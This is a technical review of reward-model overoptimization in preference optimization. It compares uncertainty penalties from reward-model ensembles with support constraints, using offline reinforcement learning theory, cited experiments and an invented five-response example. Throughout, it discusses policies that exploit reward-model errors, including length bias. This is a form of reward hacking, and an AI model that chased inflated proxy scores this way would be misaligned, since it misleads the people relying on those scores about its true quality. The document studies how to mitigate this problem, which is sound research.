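# Penalizing uncertain rewards versus keeping to supported outputs in preference optimization

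## Why reward models fail on outputs they have not seen

Preference optimization methods train a language model on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers use them late in training, once the model can write fluent text, because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

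A reward model's score is an estimate of a response's quality. It tends to be decent for responses similar to the ones people compared to train the model, but it is an extrapolation for anything else. Training that searches for high scores will eventually reach responses whose scores are high by mistake. The score then keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

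One broad remedy, an uncertainty penalty, lowers a response's score according to how unreliable the score looks. Developers usually judge this by how much the scores from several reward models differ. The other, a support constraint, gives the language model no credit for responses that have little or no chance of appearing in the preference data, whatever their scores. Where the two remedies differ depends on how the scores arise.

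### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is a list of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one a rater preferred. Most developers turn labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

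P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small on average, where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l the other one:

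loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Because the loss depends only on this difference, comparisons cannot determine an absolute level of reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so developers have to fix a zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for instance, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

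The loss contains only responses that somebody compared. The score of every other response is a by-product of how the network happens to generalize.

### Searching for a high score

The language model in training is called the policy, written π, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It starts as a copy of a reference model, π_ref, normally one that developers have already trained on good example answers. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the higher-scoring responses more probable, in small steps. PPO does not maximize the bare score. It maximizes

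r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The log ratio, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from that model. Stiennon and colleagues included the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the same penalty at each token, with the stated aim of reducing overoptimization.

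Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known exact solution to the penalized objective:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it is too expensive to be practical. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward constant cancels, and what remains is a loss in the policy alone:

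loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

A developer can now train directly on the stored pairs without drawing new samples from the policy. In a sense, there is still a reward model, because β times the log ratio serves as the reward.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's weights. It draws N responses from the reference model, scores each one with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), a larger N raises the chance of finding an excellent response, but it can also let a poor response get the highest score because of errors in the tail of the distribution.

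### What the data cover

Let μ, the data distribution, give the probability of each response appearing in the preference data. In the textbook case, developers sample the pairs from the reference model and then have people label them, so μ equals π_ref. The two often differ because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, practitioners like to reuse public datasets, whose responses came from another model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred responses, which reduces the difference between μ and π_ref but does not eliminate it.

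The standard way to express how well the data cover a policy is the coverage coefficient:

C(π) = average, over responses y from π, of π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define C(π) with π_ref in the denominator because they assume the textbook case. Suppose the data contain four responses to a prompt in equal shares. A policy that also produces them in equal shares has C(π) = 1, and a policy that always gives the same one of the four has C(π) = 4. If the policy always gives a response that appears once in 100,000 draws from the data distribution, C(π) is 100,000. If it always gives a response that the data could never contain, C(π) is infinite.

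This ratio matters because training controls the reward model's error only on average over the data. Suppose a reward model is perfect except on that one-in-100,000 response, which it overrates by five points. Its mean squared error over the data is 25/100,000, or 0.00025, which is too small for an ordinary validation test to detect. But if a policy always gives that response, the reward model's average error on the policy's outputs is five points. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average error is at most √(C(π) × mean squared error over the data) for any policy, which here is √(100,000 × 0.00025), or exactly five. Better algorithms cannot remove the dependence on coverage entirely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that any method of choosing responses will in some cases fall short of a good policy by at least a quarter of the same square root, computed with the good policy's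 coverage.

How much the data must cover also depends on the training method. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), the guarantee for RLHF requires the data to cover only policies within a KL limit of the reference model, while the guarantee for DPO requires it to cover all policies.

Reward models sometimes score unseen responses accurately, however. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with human labelers 66.5% of the time, while the labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. C(π) counts every unfamiliar wording as equally dangerous, so it does not account for this sort of generalization.

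### Too little data, or raters who disagree

Uncertainty about a reward can come from too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or from disagreement among raters (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce the first but not the second. For example, if 60% of raters prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A thousand more raters with the same split would make that estimate very precise, but the raters would disagree as much as before.

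Raters often disagree. In the summarization project, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) flipped a quarter of its artificial labels to imitate such disagreement. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) separates rater disagreement from missing knowledge. Each reward model predicts a distribution of scores to capture the spread in human preferences, while disagreement between several such models indicates missing knowledge. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction, using repeated annotations to measure rater disagreement and an ensemble of value estimates to measure missing knowledge.

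The uncertainty that matters for overoptimization comes from a lack of data. A penalty on rater disagreement would push a policy away from contested subjects, even those covered by many comparisons. According to the overview in *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to estimate uncertainty from a lack of data is with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task with different random seeds or data samples.

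### How the failure grows with pressure

Early evidence of this failure came from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained several policies against one reward model with different KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse than the reward model predicted. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

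Human labels at that scale are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimization.

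One of their test prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", at a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy put at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Single prompts are erratic (at N = 30,000 the gold score for this one was back up to 0.55), but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score fits

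best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight in PPO. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α / (2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered little, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

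Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better within the training data, the proxy may go on favoring length well past the point where it helps. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because it would waste some of the search but the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. Their explanation is a plausible reading of the curves, though the experiment did not measure how far the responses responsible for the fall lay from the training pairs.

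"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty let policies reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not improve the gold score at that KL. The penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as ending the run by hand would have. The paper warns that this result could depend on its hyperparameters. Later theory suggests that KL penalties may fall short because they penalize large probability ratios too lightly.

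The same shape appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in KL.

### KL as a gauge of pressure

All these experiments use KL to measure how hard the optimizer has searched. This works well within one method, because KL grows steadily as training continues or as N rises, but it doesn't work for comparing methods. For best-of-N the usual formula is KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, so N = 1,000 gives only 5.9 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). In reinforcement learning each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Coste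 and colleagues took best-of-N up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats, while their charts for PPO run to 150 nats. That doesn't mean PPO searched eighteen times as hard. A policy can drift in ways that raise KL but have no bearing on the reward, and a tiny, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while barely raising KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

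*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that even the best-of-N formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that N draws almost never repeat one.

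The amount of preference data limits how much optimization is worthwhile. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean scaling law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward. In that model, comparisons give no information about responses outside them, so the best estimate of those responses' rewards is the overall average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so a policy can at best pick the top one of those, and the best of n normal draws improves only as √(log n). The attainable gain therefore scales as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL budget, which means ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by only about 2.3 nats.

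The tests of the prediction about M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, although for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well as √(log M). The tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they do not show what would happen with PPO. The independence assumption also rules out the generalization that Stiennon and colleagues observed on news articles.

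### Five invented responses

An invented example shows how the choice between an uncertainty penalty and a support constraint affects which response is selected. Five reward models, sharing a zero point, score five possible responses to one prompt. The penalty selects the response with the highest mean score minus half the variance, the form and weight that worked best for Coste and colleagues. The support constraint selects the response with the highest mean score among those the data cover well.

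| Response | Coverage | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Mean − ½ variance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | unseen | 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.45 | −0.5 |
| C | unseen | 2.4, 2.45, 2.5, 2.55, 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 2.50 | −1.0 |
| D | unseen | 2.1, 2.15, 2.2, 2.25, 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.005 | 2.20 | 2.2 |
| E | good | 1.45, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.55 | 1.5 | 0.001 | 1.50 | 0.2 |

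Suppose at first that only A and B are available. B has the higher plain mean because two of the models score it far too highly, so the user gets a response worth −0.5. The penalty lowers B's score to 0.45 and barely changes A's, so it selects A. The support constraint also selects A, since B is not in the data.

The example can also include a response D that nobody compared but that the reward models score correctly, as they did many of the news summaries. The penalty then selects D, which has a real quality of 2.2, while the support constraint still selects A, which is 1.2 points worse.

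A further response, C, resembles D in its scores: it is unseen, it scores high, and the five models agree closely on it. But it is the worst of the responses. The penalty selects C, and tuning the penalty weight does not help, because C and D have equal variances and so C stays ahead of D at any weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* explicitly assumes that some function of the measured uncertainty bounds the size of the reward error, and C violates that assumption. The support constraint still selects A because it excludes unseen responses, which is also why it missed D.

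The last output, E, is a long-winded answer of a kind the data cover thoroughly. Raters liked length and the reward models learned that preference, so all five models score E near 1.5, although its true reward is 0.2. The support constraint now selects E instead of A. The uncertainty penalty doesn't guard against E either, because the models agree, and it avoids E only because C scores even higher. Neither rule selects D when all five outputs are available.

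Real reward models do favor longer outputs, although the raters are not always the cause. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. When the raters are the cause, as with E, collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only make the models more confident in the value 1.5. Experiments with a gold reward model cannot detect this problem, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues list this gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

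## What offline reinforcement learning theory guarantees for each approach

Training on a stored set of comparisons is a case of offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose good actions using a fixed dataset, without trying any out. Much of the interest comes from fields such as medicine and driving, where records are plentiful but experiments are expensive or dangerous. An offline learner that overrates an action can't correct its estimate by taking the action and seeing a poor result, as an online learner would.

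In the general reinforcement learning problem, each action also affects the next situation. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of RLHF that many methods instead treat each prompt separately, with the whole response as a single action that earns one reward. This simplification shortens the main proofs to a few lines. Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the reward model's estimate, and J(π) is the average true reward of a policy π. A guarantee is an upper bound on J(π\*) − J(π̂), the amount by which the trained policy π̂ falls short of a comparator π\*. The comparator can be any policy we want to match.

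### Why the highest estimate is a bad guide

The obvious method is the greedy one, which chooses the policy with the highest average r̂. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) trace its failure to using the same data to estimate rewards and to choose the policy. For a response fixed in advance, the errors in r̂ may well average out to zero. But the greedy method picks a response because its estimate is high, so it tends to pick responses whose rewards are overestimated. The problem is worst for responses that are rare in the data, because their estimates vary most.

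*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single prompt. The best response always earns 1/2 and makes up most of the dataset. Each of the others earns 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If ten of these others appear once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one earns 1, in which case the greedy method returns a response that did. The paper also proves that for any dataset size of 500 ratings or more, there is a problem in which the best response accounts for over 90% of the data and the greedy choice still falls almost 0.3 short of it on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

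The standard remedy is pessimism, which means choosing a policy based on a cautious lower estimate of its value. Online algorithms often add a bonus for uncertainty because trying an uncertain action brings in new information, whereas Jin and colleagues subtract that bonus.

### The guarantee for an uncertainty penalty

Suppose that for every prompt and response there is a known number b such that the true reward lies between r̂ − b and r̂ + b. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average of r̂ − b, and write E_π for an average over the responses of π. Then, for any comparator π\* among the policies searched:

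J(π̂) ≥ E_π̂[r̂ − b], because r is never below r̂ − b
E_π̂[r̂ − b] ≥ E_π\*[r̂ − b], because π̂ maximizes this quantity
E_π\*[r̂ − b] ≥ J(π\*) − 2 E_π\*[b], because r̂ is never below r − b

So the trained policy loses at most twice the average of b under the comparator. Uncertainty about responses that the comparator never gives does not enter the bound at all. The same steps for the greedy method give

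J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π\*[b] + E_π̂[b]

The last term is the average of b under the greedy policy's own choices, and those are often the responses with the largest b.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the same argument for a finite list of options, though the researchers believe it was already folklore. Jin and colleagues extend it to problems with many steps, where the penalties add up across steps. They also show that, in problems with a linear structure, no method can in general avoid a loss proportional to the comparator's average uncertainty. If the comparator is the reference model, the argument limits how much worse than its starting point training can make the policy.

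All of this depends on b being valid. The upper limit, r ≤ r̂ + b, matters only for the comparator's responses, but the lower limit has to hold for every response the policy might give, which in practice means all responses. Response C in the invented example had five scores between 2.4 and 2.6 and a true value of −1. A valid b for it would be at least 3.5, far larger than a penalty calculated from the spread of those scores. The theorem does not apply to such a penalty, even if the penalty works well on other responses.

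### Caution about responses and caution about policies

A large enough b is always valid, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to b. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) warn that too much pessimism can be as damaging as too little, because it rules out good policies. They consider methods that calculate a separate lower bound for each action especially prone to this. Their method instead judges a whole policy by the lowest value it gets from any value function consistent with the data.

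Penalizing each response separately can miss a policy with a better worst-case reward. Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well. One gives response P a reward of 1 and response Q a reward of 0, and the other gives the reverse. Both give a third response 0.3. P and Q could each have a reward as low as 0, so a response-by-response penalty selects the third response. But a policy that gives P and Q half the time each has an average reward of 0.5 under either function.

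This kind of pessimism is hard to apply to a language model because it requires searching over all the reward functions that fit the data. According to Huang and colleagues in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, implementing such algorithms directly at the scale of language models requires departing from the theory or making unrealistic assumptions. A penalty on each response is much easier to calculate, which helps explain its popularity.

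### The guarantee from coverage

The second guarantee needs no b. It rests on the earlier limit on a policy's average reward error, which has a short proof. Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on response y, and let ε be its root-mean-square error on the data, so that ε² is the average of e² under the data distribution μ. For a single prompt, the average error under a policy π is

Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ [π(y)/√μ(y)] · [√μ(y) e(y)]

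The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Here the first sum of squares is Σ π(y)²/μ(y), which is exactly the coverage coefficient C(π), and the second is ε². Therefore

average error under π ≤ ε √C(π)

Averaging over prompts gives the same result. For every policy with C(π) ≤ M, the estimated average reward is off by at most ε√M. If a developer picks the policy in this set with the highest average r̂, its true average reward is therefore at most 2ε√M below that of any other policy in the set, even though the choice within the set is greedy.

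In the earlier example of a one-in-100,000 response that scores five points too high, ε is about 0.016. If C(π) ≤ 100, the average error is at most 0.16. A policy that otherwise follows the data reaches C(π) = 100 when it gives the bad response about 3% of the time. Its average error is then just under 0.16, so the inequality is nearly exact here.

A support constraint that admits only responses with probability at least 1/M under μ imposes this limit, because no ratio π/μ can then exceed M. Excluding only responses with zero probability under μ is a much weaker constraint, which makes C(π) finite if there are finitely many responses, but not necessarily small.

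One can also subtract ε√C(π) from each policy's average score. The penalty proof then applies to whole policies, and the loss is at most 2ε√C(π\*). The chi-squared divergence equals C(π) up to a shift and a scale, so penalizing it is also a form of pessimism. The two approaches therefore overlap, and the choice in practice depends on where the measure of uncertainty comes from.

Comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards, so Huang and colleagues apply the argument to the error in the estimated reward difference between a policy's response and one from the reference model. This is enough to compare two policies, since the gap between them is also a difference. Their bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons, but it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer a response with a five-point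 lead in reward 99.3% of the time and one with a six-point lead 99.8% of the time, so distinguishing the two leads takes a great many labels.

### What each guarantee asks for

The penalty requires a valid error limit for every response, while the coverage guarantee requires only good average accuracy on the data and a limit on C(π). The coverage requirements are easier to check, because held-out comparisons give at least a rough idea of average accuracy, though they can miss very rare errors. They can't test b on a response that nobody compared. Calculating C(π) also requires knowing μ, which is straightforward if the reference model wrote the responses but much harder with a public dataset from several unknown models.

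The penalty has a harder requirement, but it lets the policy use an unseen response such as D, provided that b is valid and small for that response.

The limit on C(π) is severe for long outputs. Coverage coefficients multiply across tokens, so a policy with a coefficient of only 1.05 at each token has a C(π) of about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

### A finite list of responses

With a short list of K possible responses and direct ratings between 0 and 1, both guarantees come down to counting. If n ratings follow the data distribution, response y receives about nμ(y) of them, and the error of its average rating is on the order of 1/√(nμ(y)). Rashidinejad and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, to set

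b(y) = c / √(nμ(y)), with c = √(log(2K/δ) / 2)

(They use the actual count in place of nμ(y).) With probability at least 1 − δ, every b is valid at once. The average penalty under a policy is c/√n times the sum of π(y)/√μ(y). Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to that sum, with 1 as the second factor in each product, gives

E_π[b] ≤ c √(K · C(π) / n)

The coverage guarantee gives the same expression without the constant. If the squared error on y is about 1/(nμ(y)), its average over the data is the sum of μ(y)/(nμ(y)), which is K/n. The limit ε√C(π) is then √(K · C(π)/n). Both methods use the same counts, and a response is uncertain because it is poorly covered.

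For example, suppose 10,000 ratings are spread over four responses, one with 2,000 ratings and another with 10. For 95% confidence, c is about 1.6, so the penalty is 0.04 for the first response and 0.50, half the scale, for the second. A policy that always gives the first has C(π) = 5, and one that always gives the second has C(π) = 1,000. The formula with K would put their average penalties at 0.07 and 1.01, twice the actual values, because Cauchy–Schwarz is loose for a policy that gives only one response. Calculating the penalty separately for each response can therefore give a bound that is tighter by a factor of up to √K.

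Counts can't be used this way for a language model, because almost every possible response has a count of zero. Theory for large models replaces K with the logarithm of the number of reward functions under consideration and assumes that one of them is correct. This still gives average accuracy on the data, so the coverage guarantee still holds, but it does not give a b for each unseen response. The penalty has to rely on some other measure, such as disagreement within an ensemble, and the proof no longer guarantees that this measure is large enough.

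### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

A single-policy coverage guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparator policy, while an all-policy coverage guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. The greedy method generally gets only an all-policy guarantee. Its loss includes the error under the policy it chooses, and because that policy isn't known in advance, the bound has to allow for every policy it could choose.

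For a language model, the gap is very large. For a short factual prompt, a few good answers may each appear in 5% of draws, so a policy that always gives the same one of them has C(π) = 20. For all-policy coverage, the data would have to contain every string the model could learn to write, including the bad ones, and each would have to appear reasonably often.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) showed that a more conservative update can, in certain settings, find approximately the best policy within the region the data explored, without assuming that the data cover everything. In the analysis by Jin and colleagues, the loss relative to the best policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy's situations and actions, even though the algorithm is not told what the policy is.

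A method that stays close to its data can still do better than the data average if there are enough examples of a good response, even when such responses are not typical. Suppose 1,900 of 2,000 ratings are for a response worth 0.4 and 100 are for one worth 0.9, so the data average is 0.425. The penalty on the better response is about 0.15, which lowers its value to roughly 0.75. This is still well above the value of the other response, so the pessimistic rule selects the better one.

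Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio π/μ, which is at least as big as the average ratio C(π), and write C\* for the best policy's largest ratio. For one prompt, the penalty's loss is at most on the order of √(C\*/n), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors when C\* is 2 or more. The same upper limit holds when the loss is measured against any covered policy, even if it isn't the best one.

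When C\* is below 2, the best response makes up more than half the data, so returning the most common response is better, with a loss that shrinks exponentially in n. This imitation fails completely when C\* exceeds 2. A very heavy penalty also selects the most common response, because the count outweighs the rating, while a penalty near zero gives the greedy choice. For a single prompt, the penalty's weight therefore determines how much the method relies on the estimates and how much it copies the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no one setting is best for both ranges of C\*.

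With two or more prompts, surprisingly, the conflict disappears. For S prompts, the penalty achieves the best possible rate at every level of coverage, up to logarithmic factors:

√(S(C\* − 1)/n) + S/n

The last term comes from prompts for which a good response never appears in the data. Real preference datasets seldom repeat a prompt, so S/n is close to one and the formula gives no guarantee. As with the number of responses, the theory is useful for language models only with an added assumption about how reward estimates generalize.

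### Is pessimism really optimal?

Xiao and colleagues dispute the idea that these results single out pessimism. They study a finite list in which each response has a fixed number of ratings, and rules that choose the highest value of

average rating + α / √(number of ratings)

A rule with a negative α is pessimistic, one with α at zero is greedy, and one with a positive α is optimistic. The minimax criterion compares these rules by their largest expected loss over all problems with given rating counts. No rule can bring this loss below the order of 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest number of ratings for any response. Every rule with α in the usual confidence range comes within a logarithmic factor of that bound, whatever the sign of α. The response with the fewest ratings could be the best one or a poor one, and a rule that handles the first case well tends to handle the second badly.

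A finer test is whether a rule comes close to the best on each problem separately. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule does, using two problems in which a rule chooses between two responses with normally distributed ratings. The first response is better in one problem, and the second is better in the other. For each problem, a rule that leans slightly toward the better response does very well, and its worst-case loss is good enough to make it a legitimate benchmark. Any single rule has to compromise between the two problems, and on at least one of them its loss exceeds the benchmark's by a factor that grows exponentially with √n_min.

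The counterargument, much of it from the same paper, is that situations favoring optimism are unusual. Pessimism does well if the data cover at least one good response, whereas optimism needs the data to cover every response worse than some good one, because a bad response without enough data can still look promising. Suppose half of ten responses, chosen at random, have unlimited ratings and the others have one each. The upper bound on loss is then lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. This compares bounds rather than actual losses, but in simulations the share of problems on which pessimism was the best rule also approached 100% as the number of responses grew.

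Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion under which pessimism does better than the greedy and optimistic rules. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by the difficulty of predicting the best response's value when it is known which response is best. For pessimism, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of ratings. The ratio has no such limit for the other two rules. The criterion gives most weight to problems where the data are informative about the best response, so only people who expect to have such data will find it persuasive.

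Rashidinejad and colleagues limit C\* from the start, which builds in the assumption that the data cover good outputs. This is why the greedy method fails in their analysis but passes the minimax test in the analysis without that limit. The assumption is reasonable for preference optimization because the responses often come from a model already trained on good answers. The data should therefore include some good answers, though no dataset could include every bad one. If the reference model cannot produce a good answer to some prompt, however, pessimism will steer the policy toward the best of the poor ones.

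### When preferences do not follow a reward

Every guarantee so far assumes that each response has a reward and that raters tend to prefer the response with the higher reward. But preferences can form a cycle, with P usually beating Q, Q beating R, and R beating P. A group of raters can produce such a cycle by majority vote even if each rater is consistent.

There may then be no best response, so theorists look instead for a minimax winner, the policy that does best against its toughest rival. In a symmetric cycle of three, the winner gives each response a third of the time, and no rival beats it more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of a minimax winner is not enough to find one. They construct two problems that differ only in the raters' preferences, each with a minimax winner whose largest ratio π/μ is at most 2. For any algorithm, no matter how many comparisons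 it uses, the expected shortfall on one of the two problems is at least 1/8. This bound is modest, since on their scale it means that some rival beats the resulting policy about 53% of the time.

A simple case shows how this can happen. The data contain only responses F and G, in equal shares, and raters are evenly split between them. A third response, H, never appears. In one possible world, raters prefer F to H 75% of the time and always prefer H to G. In the other, they prefer G to H 75% of the time and always prefer H to F. Always giving F is unbeatable in the first world, always giving G is unbeatable in the second, and the data cover both policies well. But the observed comparisons are the same in both worlds, so no algorithm can use them to distinguish the two. The best hedge is to give all three responses equally often, and some other policy still beats it 58% of the time.

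Neither world would be possible if preferences came from a reward function. Raters are evenly split between F and G, so the two would have equal rewards, and H could not beat one and lose to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing a response with a few others determines how it would fare against any response whose reward is known. Without a reward function, the result of one pairing doesn't determine the result of another, so how a policy ranks can depend on a pairing that no rater saw. The theorem applies to any algorithm, including those that use an uncertainty penalty or a support constraint.

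A stronger assumption about the data does help. Huang and colleagues analyze a self-play method, in which the policy repeatedly trains against its own current version using a preference model learned from the data. The method comes close to a minimax winner if the toughest rival to the final policy is only slightly tougher than the toughest one the data cover. This condition is stronger than coverage of the winner but much weaker than coverage of every policy. It can fail in the case of F, G and H, because the data do not cover H, which may be the toughest rival. The error also grows faster with the coverage limit, in proportion to the limit rather than to its square root as it does with a reward.

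## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Counting ratings doesn't work for a language model, so most developers base an uncertainty penalty on disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. If several models trained on the same comparisons give a response very different scores, the comparisons probably did not determine how good it is.

In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for one answer to the question of who created Superman varied widely. Banerjee and Gopalan attribute this to small preference datasets and the randomness of training, which usually stops after one or two passes over the data.

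### From several scores to one

The method adds little to ordinary RLHF. A developer trains several reward models instead of one, scores each of the policy's responses with all of them, and combines the scores into one reward. PPO or best-of-N then maximizes it as it would any other reward.

The reward models have to differ somehow. Coste and colleagues gave all of theirs the same comparisons and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. They didn't divide the data among the models, because a reward model trained on less data performs worse. They then tried three ways of combining the scores:

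mean rule: the average score
minimum rule: the lowest score
variance rule: the average score − λ · the variance of the scores

The mean rule reduces random error but isn't conservative. If one of five models overrates a response by ten points, the average rises by two, and a policy can exploit that. The minimum rule protects against this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. It has no setting to tune, but it uses the lowest score even when the other four models are right. λ determines where the variance rule falls between the two.

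For response B in the earlier example, with scores of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the minimum rule gives 0.5, close to the variance rule's 0.45. All five models score B above its true value of −0.5, so neither rule gets near that value.

The models' scores need a common zero point before they are combined, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix one. A different zero point in one model does not change how the mean rule ranks responses, since it shifts them all equally. But under the minimum rule, a model whose scores all run three points lower than the others would supply the minimum nearly every time, and the ensemble would behave like that one model.

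### One formula behind the three rules

These rules began as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat a response's reward as a random quantity with distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives equal weight to each model's score. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but who pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

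r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, gives the adversary's best choice:

Q\*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, with C = E_p[e^(−r/β)]

The adversary moves weight toward the low scores. Taking logs, log(Q\*/p) = −r/β − log C, so the cost β · KL(Q\* ‖ p) equals −E_Q\*[r] − β log C. When this is added to E_Q\*[r], the average reward cancels and leaves

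r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

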